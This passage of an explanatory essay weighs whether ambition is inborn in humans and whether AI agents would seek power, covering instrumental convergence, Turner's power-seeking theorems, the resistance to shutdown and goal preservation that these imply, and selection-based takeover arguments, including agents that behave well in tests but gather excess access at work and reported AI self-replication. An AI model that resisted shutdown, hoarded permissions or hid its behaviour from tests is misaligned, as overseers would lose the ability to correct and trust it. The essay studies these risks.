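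Other trials give reason for caution. In an earlier one, with 121 women, a single dose of testosterone made people offer fairer deals in a bargaining game, perhaps to avoid the humiliation of a refusal. But women who believed they had received testosterone made less fair offers, whether or not they had. In a much larger trial, published in 2025, researchers gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo and found no effect on their willingness to take risks, compete or be generous. A well-known claim that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone came from an experiment with 42 people, but researchers who repeated it with 200 people found no such effect. So far, the hormonal evidence doesn't strongly support either kind of motive.

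Genetic studies deal with differences between people. If twins of both kinds grow up in equally similar conditions, a simple estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If identical twins correlated at 0.30 in how far they had risen as leaders and fraternal twins at 0.15, the heritability would be 0.30. That is about what researchers found in 2006 when they compared 238 identical and 188 fraternal male twins from Minnesota on whether they had held leadership positions. A later American study put the figure at 24%. Estimates are higher for a personality trait called social potency, which covers being forceful and enjoying leadership. In a study that included twins who had grown up apart, its heritability was 54%, and the home in which people grew up made little difference.

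Chimpanzees differ in a similar way. Among 145 chimpanzees in zoos, dominance was the only one of six personality traits with clear evidence of heritability, estimated at about 63%. Keepers and other observers rated the animals' personalities, so the estimate applies to how pushy a chimpanzee seems, not to what it wants.

People probably inherit differences in how much they like to lead, and natural selection could act on those differences. But the differences may come from other inherited qualities, such as strength or intelligence, so heritability estimates can't show whether people want to lead for its own sake. The estimates have still become part of a debate about whether evolution had to give people a desire for status at all.

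### Could a wish for options explain ambition?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks a much more general motive can explain the drive for social power. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that people seek status, power, money and knowledge because all of them increase what a person can bring about in the future. That ability is useful for almost any goal, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Having children lies too far ahead for a young brain to plan for, so selection would have favoured a goal that gives feedback sooner. On this view, the motive is inborn but isn't specifically about other people.

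Cannell takes his measure from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who call it empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens to it later. If A is the agent's actions and S is its future state, empowerment is

E = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions. I(A; S) is the mutual information between actions and future states:

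I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a state s. p(s|a) is the probability that the action leads to the state, and p(s) is the probability of the state over all actions. The ratio is large when an action makes a state much more likely than it would otherwise be. If the agent's actions make no difference, p(s|a) equals p(s), the logarithm is zero, and the agent has no empowerment.

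When each action has only one possible result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A carpenter who can make any one of four things this week has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If he also has an apprentice who will do any one of four other jobs on request, he can choose among 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits.

The apprentice adds these 2 bits only if he does as he is told. Suppose he follows instructions half the time and otherwise picks one of the four jobs at random. He then does the requested job with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125, and he adds only about 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of what an obedient apprentice adds. A skilled colleague who does excellent work but never takes requests adds no empowerment, although the workshop may earn far more with her there. Because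 empowerment measures control rather than benefit, it looks like a plausible source of a wish for power.

Cannell's theory could also explain why people care so much about autonomy. If a manager decides which of the four things the carpenter makes, the carpenter loses his own 2 bits. People can usually control their own actions more reliably than other people's, so freedom from a boss will often be worth more than influence over a subordinate. The results of Lammers and colleagues are therefore compatible with the theory, although the researchers didn't test it.

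In computer simulations, agents that seek only an approximation of empowerment move to the middle of rooms, pick up keys, escape from predators and learn to walk. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* adds that when several agents share a world, much of what each can achieve depends on the others, so influence over them becomes valuable. These simulations show that such a motive can produce sensible behaviour in simple worlds, but not that human brains compute anything like it.

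The measure also gives odd results. In its original form, it counts what an agent will later sense rather than the state of the world, so an agent in front of a mirror scores highly because every movement changes what it sees. Counting future states instead solves that problem, but the measure still includes outcomes the agent doesn't know how to reach. For example, somebody at a keyboard could in principle type a string of characters that would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the formula counts this among her options although she has no way of finding the right string. Cannell thinks a realistic version would have to consider only outcomes that the agent could plausibly work out how to reach.

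Cannell accepts that empowerment can't be people's only inborn motive, or they would never mate, and he treats sexual attraction and altruism as separate motives. But he thinks people learn to want status early in life. A baby has to discover how to control its own arms, and according to Cannell, the same learning process applies to its parents' beliefs. The child finds that what its parents think has a huge effect on what it is allowed to do, so it tries to control that too. In his view, an adult craves recognition out of a habit that became automatic long ago, not because he is calculating his options.

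### The case for inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes disagrees. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he accepts that people learn to want many things, such as money, because those things are useful. But he doesn't think babies could work out what will increase their options, and even adults often act in ways that help them without knowing why. A man who is quick to take revenge may have fewer enemies because people learn to leave him alone. But he takes revenge because he is angry, and may never have thought about the effect on his reputation.

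Byrnes thinks evolution gave people separate drives that together tend to increase their options. Fear of heights is one of them, because falling off a cliff would take away most of a person's options. He grants that one could call a status drive an approximation to empowerment, but says this explains almost nothing about how the drive works.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes argues that the cortex and some other regions acquire almost all their knowledge from experience, while genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what feels good or bad. The cortex develops its own concepts, which differ from person to person, so genes can't contain an instruction such as "feel pleased when Jane admires you". Byrnes thinks the inborn circuits instead use simple signals, such as eye contact and bodily arousal, to detect when another person feels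 something.

One result is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, the pleasure people feel when friends, or others who matter to them, seem to feel good about them, and the displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about them. Imagining the reaction gives a weaker version of the same feeling, and Byrnes suspects that some people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. He uses Approval Reward to explain why people take credit, avoid blame, follow fashions and want admiration. It also depends on who is watching. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how Byrnes's nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

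Approval Reward is a drive for esteem. Byrnes proposes a separate "drive to feel feared" for dominance, which makes it pleasant when others submit, as a rat does when it rolls onto its back. An animal that enjoys this will tend to get food and mates without having to fight for them. People could have one drive without much of the other. Byrnes thinks some people with psychopathic traits have very weak Approval Reward, and so don't care much what others think of them, but may still have a strong wish to dominate.

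Only the drive to feel feared would make people want power over others for its own sake, and it is the less developed part of the theory. Byrnes says he has given it little thought. As he first describes it, the drive would sometimes give a person pleasure in the wrong situation, such as when a friend submits to a bully who is threatening them both. He suggests that it may switch off when the person is frightened too. The neuron groups he proposes are also hypothetical. He doesn't know of any part of the hypothalamus or brainstem that makes a person feel high in status when stimulated, and he has asked other people whether they do.

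### Bats, babies and lock picks

Much of the argument between Byrnes and Cannell concerns what a young animal could know. Baby bats flap their arms constantly and human babies don't, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that bats must have an inborn urge to flap. Cannell replies that an animal exploring what its body can do will flap if it has wings and flail if it has arms.

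Byrnes also asks whether carrying lock picks increases a person's options. In a city, they may help if she gets locked out, but they may also get her arrested, and on a remote mountain they are only extra weight. She can't tell which actions will be empowering without knowing what situations lie ahead, and a newborn knows almost nothing about that. Cannell answers that the brain needs only a rough estimate based on what it knows so far, which for a newborn is mostly about its own limbs.

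That answer works better for limbs than for rank. A baby that waves its arm sees the result at once, but an adolescent who defers to an older rival may not benefit for ten years. The economists' models would predict a built-in desire when the benefit is this distant. Cannell would reply that options already stand in for distant benefits, so an adolescent who learns to value options needs no separate desire for rank.

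Byrnes points to twin studies in which people from similar backgrounds differ a good deal in how much they want status, partly because of their genes. He argues that if everyone learned to want status because it is useful, these people should want it about equally, and he doubts that the differences have much to do with intelligence. Cannell replies that genes could alter the general learning process, for instance by giving more weight to curiosity and less to control. A child with that balance might grow up fascinated by beetles and indifferent to popularity. This could explain the twin results without any genes specifically for wanting status.

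Another of Byrnes's arguments is harder to answer in this way. People with autism or psychopathic traits can have social drives quite unlike most people's and still be very competent. If the wish for status came from the same process that teaches people to walk, talk and solve problems, we might expect someone who hardly cared about status to have trouble learning other things too. But if Cannell's general motive has several parts, one could be weak without affecting the rest.

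### What would separate the two accounts?

Both men expect adults to seek status, including adults who say they want it for its own sake. Their accounts differ more on how this desire develops and when it should fade.

| Observation | If social drives are inborn | If people learn to want status because it brings options |
|---|---|---|
| A person keeps seeking rank at a net loss | The wish lasts, even after long experience that rank brings nothing else | The wish may last for a while out of habit, then weaken |
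| Very young animals compete for rank | Some do so before they could have learned what rank brings | They begin only after they have experienced its benefits |
| Intelligent animals of a solitary species live in a group | They show little interest in rank beyond what it gets them | They come to care about rank much as social animals do |
| A machine gives a person the same options as an obedient assistant | Some people still prefer the assistant | People have no special preference for the assistant |

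The Power Game comes closest to testing the first of these predictions, since participants paid for power that brought them nothing. But power usually does bring something outside the laboratory, so participants may have come to the experiment with a learned liking for it. Researchers could test this by having people play for weeks. If those who paid for power stopped once they saw it was worthless to them, that would favour Cannell. If they kept paying, that would favour Byrnes, though not conclusively, because a learned liking can persist even when it brings no reward, as some misers' love of money does.

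The early appearance of dominance in puppies counts against a drive that depends on adult hormones, but it doesn't show whether puppies learn to dominate or are born wanting to. Davis and Montag describe experiments in which puppies began to guard a fresh bone from five weeks of age. In nearly all the breeds tested, the number of puppies that completely controlled the bone had risen sharply by 11 weeks, long before sexual maturity at seven or eight months. Davis and Montag take this as evidence that dominance is learned, because it appears before testosterone rises. But behavior can appear before puberty without being learned, as sucking does in babies.

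A puppy that guards a bone may simply want the bone. A better test would follow one used to study fear. Young mice that have never seen a bird will flee the first time they see a dark shape expand overhead, so they can't have learned to do so from experience. Researchers could raise puppies with plenty of food and no chance to compete for it, then put them together and see whether they tried to make each other submit when there was nothing to win. Play would complicate the results, because puppies wrestle for fun and may need to do so to develop normally.

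Another problem is that nearly everyone who studies ambition studies animals that live in groups. Comparing species would help. Orangutans are about as clever as chimpanzees but spend much of their adult lives alone. If a general wish for options is enough to explain the drive for power, orangutans that grow up together in a sanctuary should learn that they benefit when others give way, and become about as interested in rank as chimpanzees in the same conditions. If the orangutans competed over food but lost interest in each other's rank as soon as it was gone, while the chimpanzees stayed interested, an inborn social drive would be the better explanation. The comparison would have to allow for other differences between the species, such as how well they tolerate company.

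The simplest test in people may be to offer them a choice between a machine and a human assistant. Both would carry out the same four tasks equally reliably, so both would add 2 bits. The participants would never meet the assistant, and he wouldn't know their names, so that they wouldn't choose him for company or admiration. Anyone who still paid extra for the assistant would be paying for another person's obedience.

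## Would an agent that never evolved want power?

Unlike the monkeys, puppies and managers in these studies, an artificial agent (a machine that chooses actions to pursue a goal) has no ancestors shaped by natural selection. If people want power because it once helped their ancestors have more children, a machine would seem to have no reason to want it.

### Intelligence without ambition

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people who expect intelligent machines to take over are confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors because intelligence helped them win rank and reproduce. But intelligence, like horns, is only a tool for reaching an animal's goals, and natural selection supplied those goals. AI systems never went through natural selection,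 so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

LeCun repeated the argument at a conference in India in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. He said machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them, and he is sure that people won't. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he expects scientists to direct AI systems much as a professor directs doctoral students, even if the systems are smarter than the scientists.

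The strongest part of the argument is that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and many people who worry about AI agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and his standard example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Elephants also support the point, since no one attributes the males' fights for dominance to greater intelligence. According to Zador and LeCun, male Asian elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate, while females live in close groups without clear hierarchies.

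The claim that the desire comes from social life is weaker. In interviews, LeCun has cited orangutans as a species that is almost as clever as ours but has no desire to dominate because it is solitary. Yet adult male orangutans are fierce rivals. Males with the wide cheek pads called flanges usually keep apart, helped by their loud calls. If two meet near a fertile female, they may fight and wound each other badly. Flanged males are more tolerant of the adult males that go for years without growing flanges. Even the 2019 article mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.

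These fights make orangutans a poor example of a species without a drive for power, though they don't prove that orangutans want power, since a male who chases off a rival may only want the female. Male elephants are also a problem for LeCun's claim, because they live in looser groups than females and fight more. Competition for mates seems to explain both cases better than sociability does. This correction does little to weaken the main argument, because machines don't compete for mates either.

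Zador and LeCun also suggest that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This claim fits badly with female bonobos, who win most of their conflicts with males, and with the trial in which testosterone did not make 1,000 men more competitive. A separate problem is that LeCun's 2026 version treats craving prestige and wanting to dominate as one desire.

The largest gap is at the end of the argument, because even if machines have no inherited drive for power, they may want it for some other reason. If a farmer needs workers for his harvest, for example, wanting the harvest is enough reason for him to give them orders, even if he doesn't enjoy it.

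### Power as a means

The main reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue them. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, and Cannell used it to explain human ambition. Bostrom's list of means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers the rest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Carlsmith concludes that an AI system pursuing the wrong objectives will generally have a reason to gain power and keep it.

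One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It has no interest in people and gets no pleasure from their obedience. But the digits of pi, unlike the farmer's harvest, never run out, so more computers would always let it calculate more of them. Anyone who switched it off would end the calculation. It therefore has a reason to control the computers and the people who could switch it off.

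So a machine could seek power without anyone building in a desire for it. But one example can't show how many goals would lead a machine to seek power. If its only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting computers would only delay the milk.

### Three outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They name Zador and LeCun among those who think that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines like people, and respond with a theorem about agents that always make the best possible choice for whatever goal they have.

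In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A and stays there. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it chooses outcome B, C or D and stays there. The agent cares only about the reward in the final outcome. The four rewards are unknown, but each comes independently from the same distribution, and no two are equal.

1. One of the four outcomes has the highest reward.
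2. Since all four rewards come from the same distribution, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best.
3. The agent goes right if the best outcome is B, C or D, so it goes right three times in four.

The agent goes right more often only because more of the things it might want are there, not because it enjoys having options. If A stands for being switched off, and staying on leads to 99 other outcomes, the agent will avoid being switched off 99 times in 100.

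The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. In six of these, A gets the 10 and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. Turner and colleagues prove that if everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, the agent goes right in at least as many assignments as it goes left. This is what they mean by saying that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

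They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards, including R(s). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average is over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 in outcome A, the average of a single draw, and 0.75 at the junction, the average of the highest of three draws.

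Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends. Otherwise, the player can still reach thousands of different situations. Most ways of rewarding these situations therefore make it best to stay alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

The original theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly and see everything relevant about their surroundings, which no real machine does. Turner later came to consider the focus on perfect choice misleading. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to many agents that choose imperfectly. The extended result depends on whether someone could redirect the agent towards other outcomes by changing its settings.

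Power in this sense is also not social power, since a hermit with a well-equipped workshop has plenty of it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies often involve gathering resources at other agents' expense, but they say that nobody yet understands when seeking power means taking it from others. Tarsney gives an example in which it doesn't. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings without having taken it from the others. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to compete for power.

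### Which goals are likely?

The figure of three in four depends on how one draws the rewards. Suppose the designers have trained the agent to accept being switched off, so that the reward for A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, while the other three still fall between 0 and 1. A is then best about 73% of the time. If instead B, C and D are three shades of grey paint that the agent values equally, it has only one distinct option on each side and goes right half the time.

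In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines what follows if an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes for the sake of argument that nothing is known about what she wants, though he thinks it reasonable to expect that a machine trained for a task would want to do that task. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even when the choice is between gathering resources and leaving them alone.

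Sia does have some biases when she faces a series of choices. Suppose that each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will probably wait on the first day, because her favourite prize is probably one of the later ones. As at the fork, one option leads to a single outcome and the other to many possible outcomes.

However, a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires will probably pull the trigger. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give her more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

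He finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results she can predict, which might even discourage her from making herself more intelligent. She is also likely to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she can still get whichever she prefers. If she also cares about the change itself, there are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If her liking for each comes from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general principle in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

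Gallow's results seriously weaken the claim that almost any goal leads to gathering resources and surviving at all costs, but not the narrower claim about keeping options open. They also have little bearing on the machines people will build, because designers don't pick goals at random. A designer might build a machine that lets people switch it off, but might also give it a goal for which resources are always useful, such as earning as much money as possible.

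### When can one position give more power than another?

Ten people apply for a job, and a committee will draw the winner's name from a hat. One member can remove a name before the draw. Another can add two extra slips for one applicant. It's hard to say which member has more power.

If a member would be happy with anyone except one dreadful applicant, removing that applicant's name is better because it guarantees a good result, while extra slips for a good applicant leave a one in twelve chance of the dreadful one. But if she wants only her friend to get the job, the extra slips are better because they raise the friend's chance to three in twelve, while removing someone else raises it to just one in nine.

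This example follows the structure of a proof by Tarsney, who measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. He looks for rankings of power that predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If one position lets the agent do better than another whatever its goal is, as a large sum of money roughly does, every agent that cares about the outcomes at all will choose it. Tarsney also has two looser rankings, which can treat control over one set of outcomes as equal to control over another. Under the stricter of these, agents are still more likely than not to choose greater power.

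Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, as the two committee members' choices do. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every such case and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to do. Predicting these choices requires knowing more about the agents' goals. For example, people who are easy to please want protection from the worst outcomes, while those who are hard to please want a better chance of the few outcomes they like.

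Survival is one of the easier cases, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get roughly the outcome that its death would have produced. Being alive therefore gives it at least as much power as being dead. This is compatible with Gallow's game of roulette, because the safe option in that game keeps Sia alive but takes away her further choices.

The other easy case is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence predicts most about machines that have a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less about machines in a world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things people want, such as a quiet life.

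### From useful to pursued

Even when power would clearly help an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

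The first is easy to believe, but fears of a takeover require the third. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

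These examples work because people and countries care about several things at once. The machine that calculates pi has only one goal, so no scruples restrain it. This also points to a weakness in Zador and LeCun's argument, because a machine that never went through natural selection inherits neither a desire to dominate nor any sympathy. Unless its designers give it some concern for people, its lack of a drive for power is not very reassuring.

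Thorstad doubts that designers would fail so badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, it refused and explained that the aim was to reduce suffering. So a machine can understand instructions better than the one Russell imagined. But what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of how an agent will act when a real task gets difficult.

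Thorstad also objects to Turner's method of counting goals. Suppose the engineers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around inside but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either engineers can make machines safe by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's many states are all much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer. But if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about being switched off also relied on that number.

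His other objection is about where goals come from. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts would reverse his preference, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of acts creates many more ways to shuffle his values, and most of them would make him a criminal. But the longer list doesn't make him any more dangerous.

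This is a strong objection to reading the three in four as a forecast, because neither upbringing nor training assigns an agent's values at random. The theorem is more useful as a warning to designers that a small mistake about what an agent values could make it resist being switched off. We can't work out how often designers make such mistakes by counting possible goals, because the rate depends on training.

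### What human ambition says about machines

People often find the instrumental argument convincing because it describes something they do themselves. They save money before they know what they will spend it on, and they can easily imagine a more intelligent agent doing the same on a larger scale. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions this inference in *AGI safety from first principles*. If evolution gave people a drive for power, it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from working out that power is useful, so human ambition is weak evidence that reasoning alone leads an agent to seek power.

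Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose first that people have no inherited drive for power, and that the chance of seeing as much ambition as we do is 90% if reasoning tends to lead to power seeking and 10% if it doesn't. Someone who started at 50% confidence that reasoning tends to lead to power seeking should move to 90%. Now suppose that people do have an inherited drive, so that ambition is likely either way, and the chances are 95% and 85% instead. The same person should move only to 53%.

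Ngo adds that nobody had to plan centuries ahead for humans to conquer the world. It was enough for many people to each extend their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. History therefore gives few examples of the long-range scheming that people fear from machines. He also thinks the instrumental argument applies only to agents that have goals large enough for power to help and that would follow their reasoning to extreme conclusions. An agent with small goals, or with the goal of remaining subordinate to people, might never seek power, however intelligent it was.

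His point weakens the evidence from people without showing that machines won't seek power. The mathematical arguments never relied on human ambition. And the point is only as strong as the case for an inherited drive, which is far from certain. The different accounts of that drive have different consequences for machines:

| If people seek power because... | ...then a machine that never evolved |
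|---|---|
| they inherited a liking for power itself | lacks this reason, but could still seek power as a means |
| they have learned or worked out that it helps with other aims | may reach the same conclusion, if it plans ahead and its aims are large enough |
| they learned to admire powerful people | may or may not acquire the wish, depending on what it learns from |
| they have a general taste for control, and power over people is a by-product | may seek power over people if its designers give it a similar taste |

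LeCun's argument is strongest if the first account is true, but even then it removes only one of the reasons a machine might have to seek power. If the second is true, human ambition is much better evidence about machines, because people would be agents that learned to seek power without an inherited drive for it. Lammers and colleagues found that people mostly want power for the sake of autonomy, which gives this account some support. But people may have inherited their desire for autonomy, and a machine might not have it.

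As with people, the difference between wanting power as a means and wanting it for itself might show only once the power was no longer useful. A machine that wanted power only to organise a conference should give it up afterwards, while one with something like a power drive would look for another conference to organise.

Machines could also gain power without wanting it. Ngo gives the example of a program that trades shares very well without understanding its effect on society. LeCun expects people to remain in charge because they will tell AI systems what to work on. But people could still give away most of their power by approving everything the systems suggest, as a manager might with an assistant.

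## Could competition or human writing give AI systems such a drive?

Competition could give AI systems a drive for power, although Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack ambition because they never went through natural selection. Companies copy the AI systems that sell and drop the ones that don't. If systems that gather power sell better, the drive could spread among machines much as it may have spread among our ancestors. A machine might also acquire the drive without selection, because today's chatbots learn mostly from human writing, and much of that writing is by or about people who wanted power.

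### Selection without genes

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will act on AI systems whether or not anyone intends it to. He relies on three conditions from Richard Lewontin, the biologist who joined Gould in borrowing the word "spandrel":

1. Variation: individuals differ.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

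The conditions don't require genes or birth, so they can apply to products. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example. Internet Explorer lost its users and died out, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as the rival browser Chrome. AI systems seem to meet the conditions too. Developers build many different systems, and reuse designs, data and training methods from one version to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

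Hendrycks then considers which systems would spread. If one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the competitor's agent has more options. It will sometimes earn more, and other firms may copy it. An agent that a firm relies on for its daily work is hard to switch off, so it will outlast one that is easy to remove. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

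Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, though he knows nothing about passing on genes. So Hendrycks could be right that AI systems that gather power will spread, even if none of them has anything like a drive for power.

The process could be quick. Suppose 1% of the agents in use are pushy, meaning they collect more access than their tasks require, and at each update companies make 20% more copies of pushy agents than of others. After 25 updates, about half of all agents would be pushy. Twenty-five human generations take more than 600 years, but a company that updates its agents every month would make 25 updates in about two years.

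### Dogs and their breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and if a dog attacked people, they often killed it or kept it from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself in the wild and competed with other models.

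Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He starts from a minimal definition of natural selection that also covers breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds mainly for selection without a breeder.

In the example above, developers could act as breeders and select against pushiness. If they test all agents at every update and discard a quarter of the pushy ones, a pushy agent leaves 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies for each copy an ordinary agent leaves, so pushiness slowly dies out. Discarding slightly more than one pushy agent in six is enough to reverse the trend.

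This works only if developers want to discard pushy agents. People have also bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. An army could keep complete control over which systems it copies and still select the most lethal ones. A firm could similarly select agents that win contracts by manipulating people.

Competition might also push developers towards systems that none of them would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear energy became safer in competitive industries, with help from regulators. Airlines know that an accident can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are hard to miss. If an agent gradually acquires permissions it doesn't need, its owner may notice only the good results, and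 buyers who don't see the danger have no reason to choose a safer system.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Even very simple programs produce cheats and parasites in an ecosystem. In the computer simulation Tierra, for example, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some evolve to live off others.

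Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't find the comparison with dogs reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to control. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help a system deceive people and escape.

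Boudry replied in a commentary in PNAS, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He points out that for decades programmers have selected chess computers for better play, and the computers now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a desire to dominate. It is weaker evidence that more capable systems will stay easy to control, since a chess computer can only play chess, while an agent that writes software and sends emails has many more ways to evade its owner's control.

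The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding, because so many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry thinks it looks like the history of dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes without any central plan. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. Boudry sees this as breeding too, while the PNAS paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. But people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

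The most serious problem for the domestication argument is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the example, suppose that one agent in 10,000 is pushy at work but behaves well in every test. Developers never catch these agents, so the agents keep their 20% advantage. The openly pushy agents die out, but after 50 updates nearly half of all agents will be pushy ones that pass the tests.

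Boudry and Friederich object that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. But an agent can deceive without intending to, as a moth does when its wings fool birds. It could happen to be pushy only in situations that the tests leave out. Boudry's better reply is that such a trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In practice, he says, companies retrain models that behave deceptively.

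In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities could let an ecosystem get started. Because the damage could be enormous, they want regulators to act before scientists agree on the risk.

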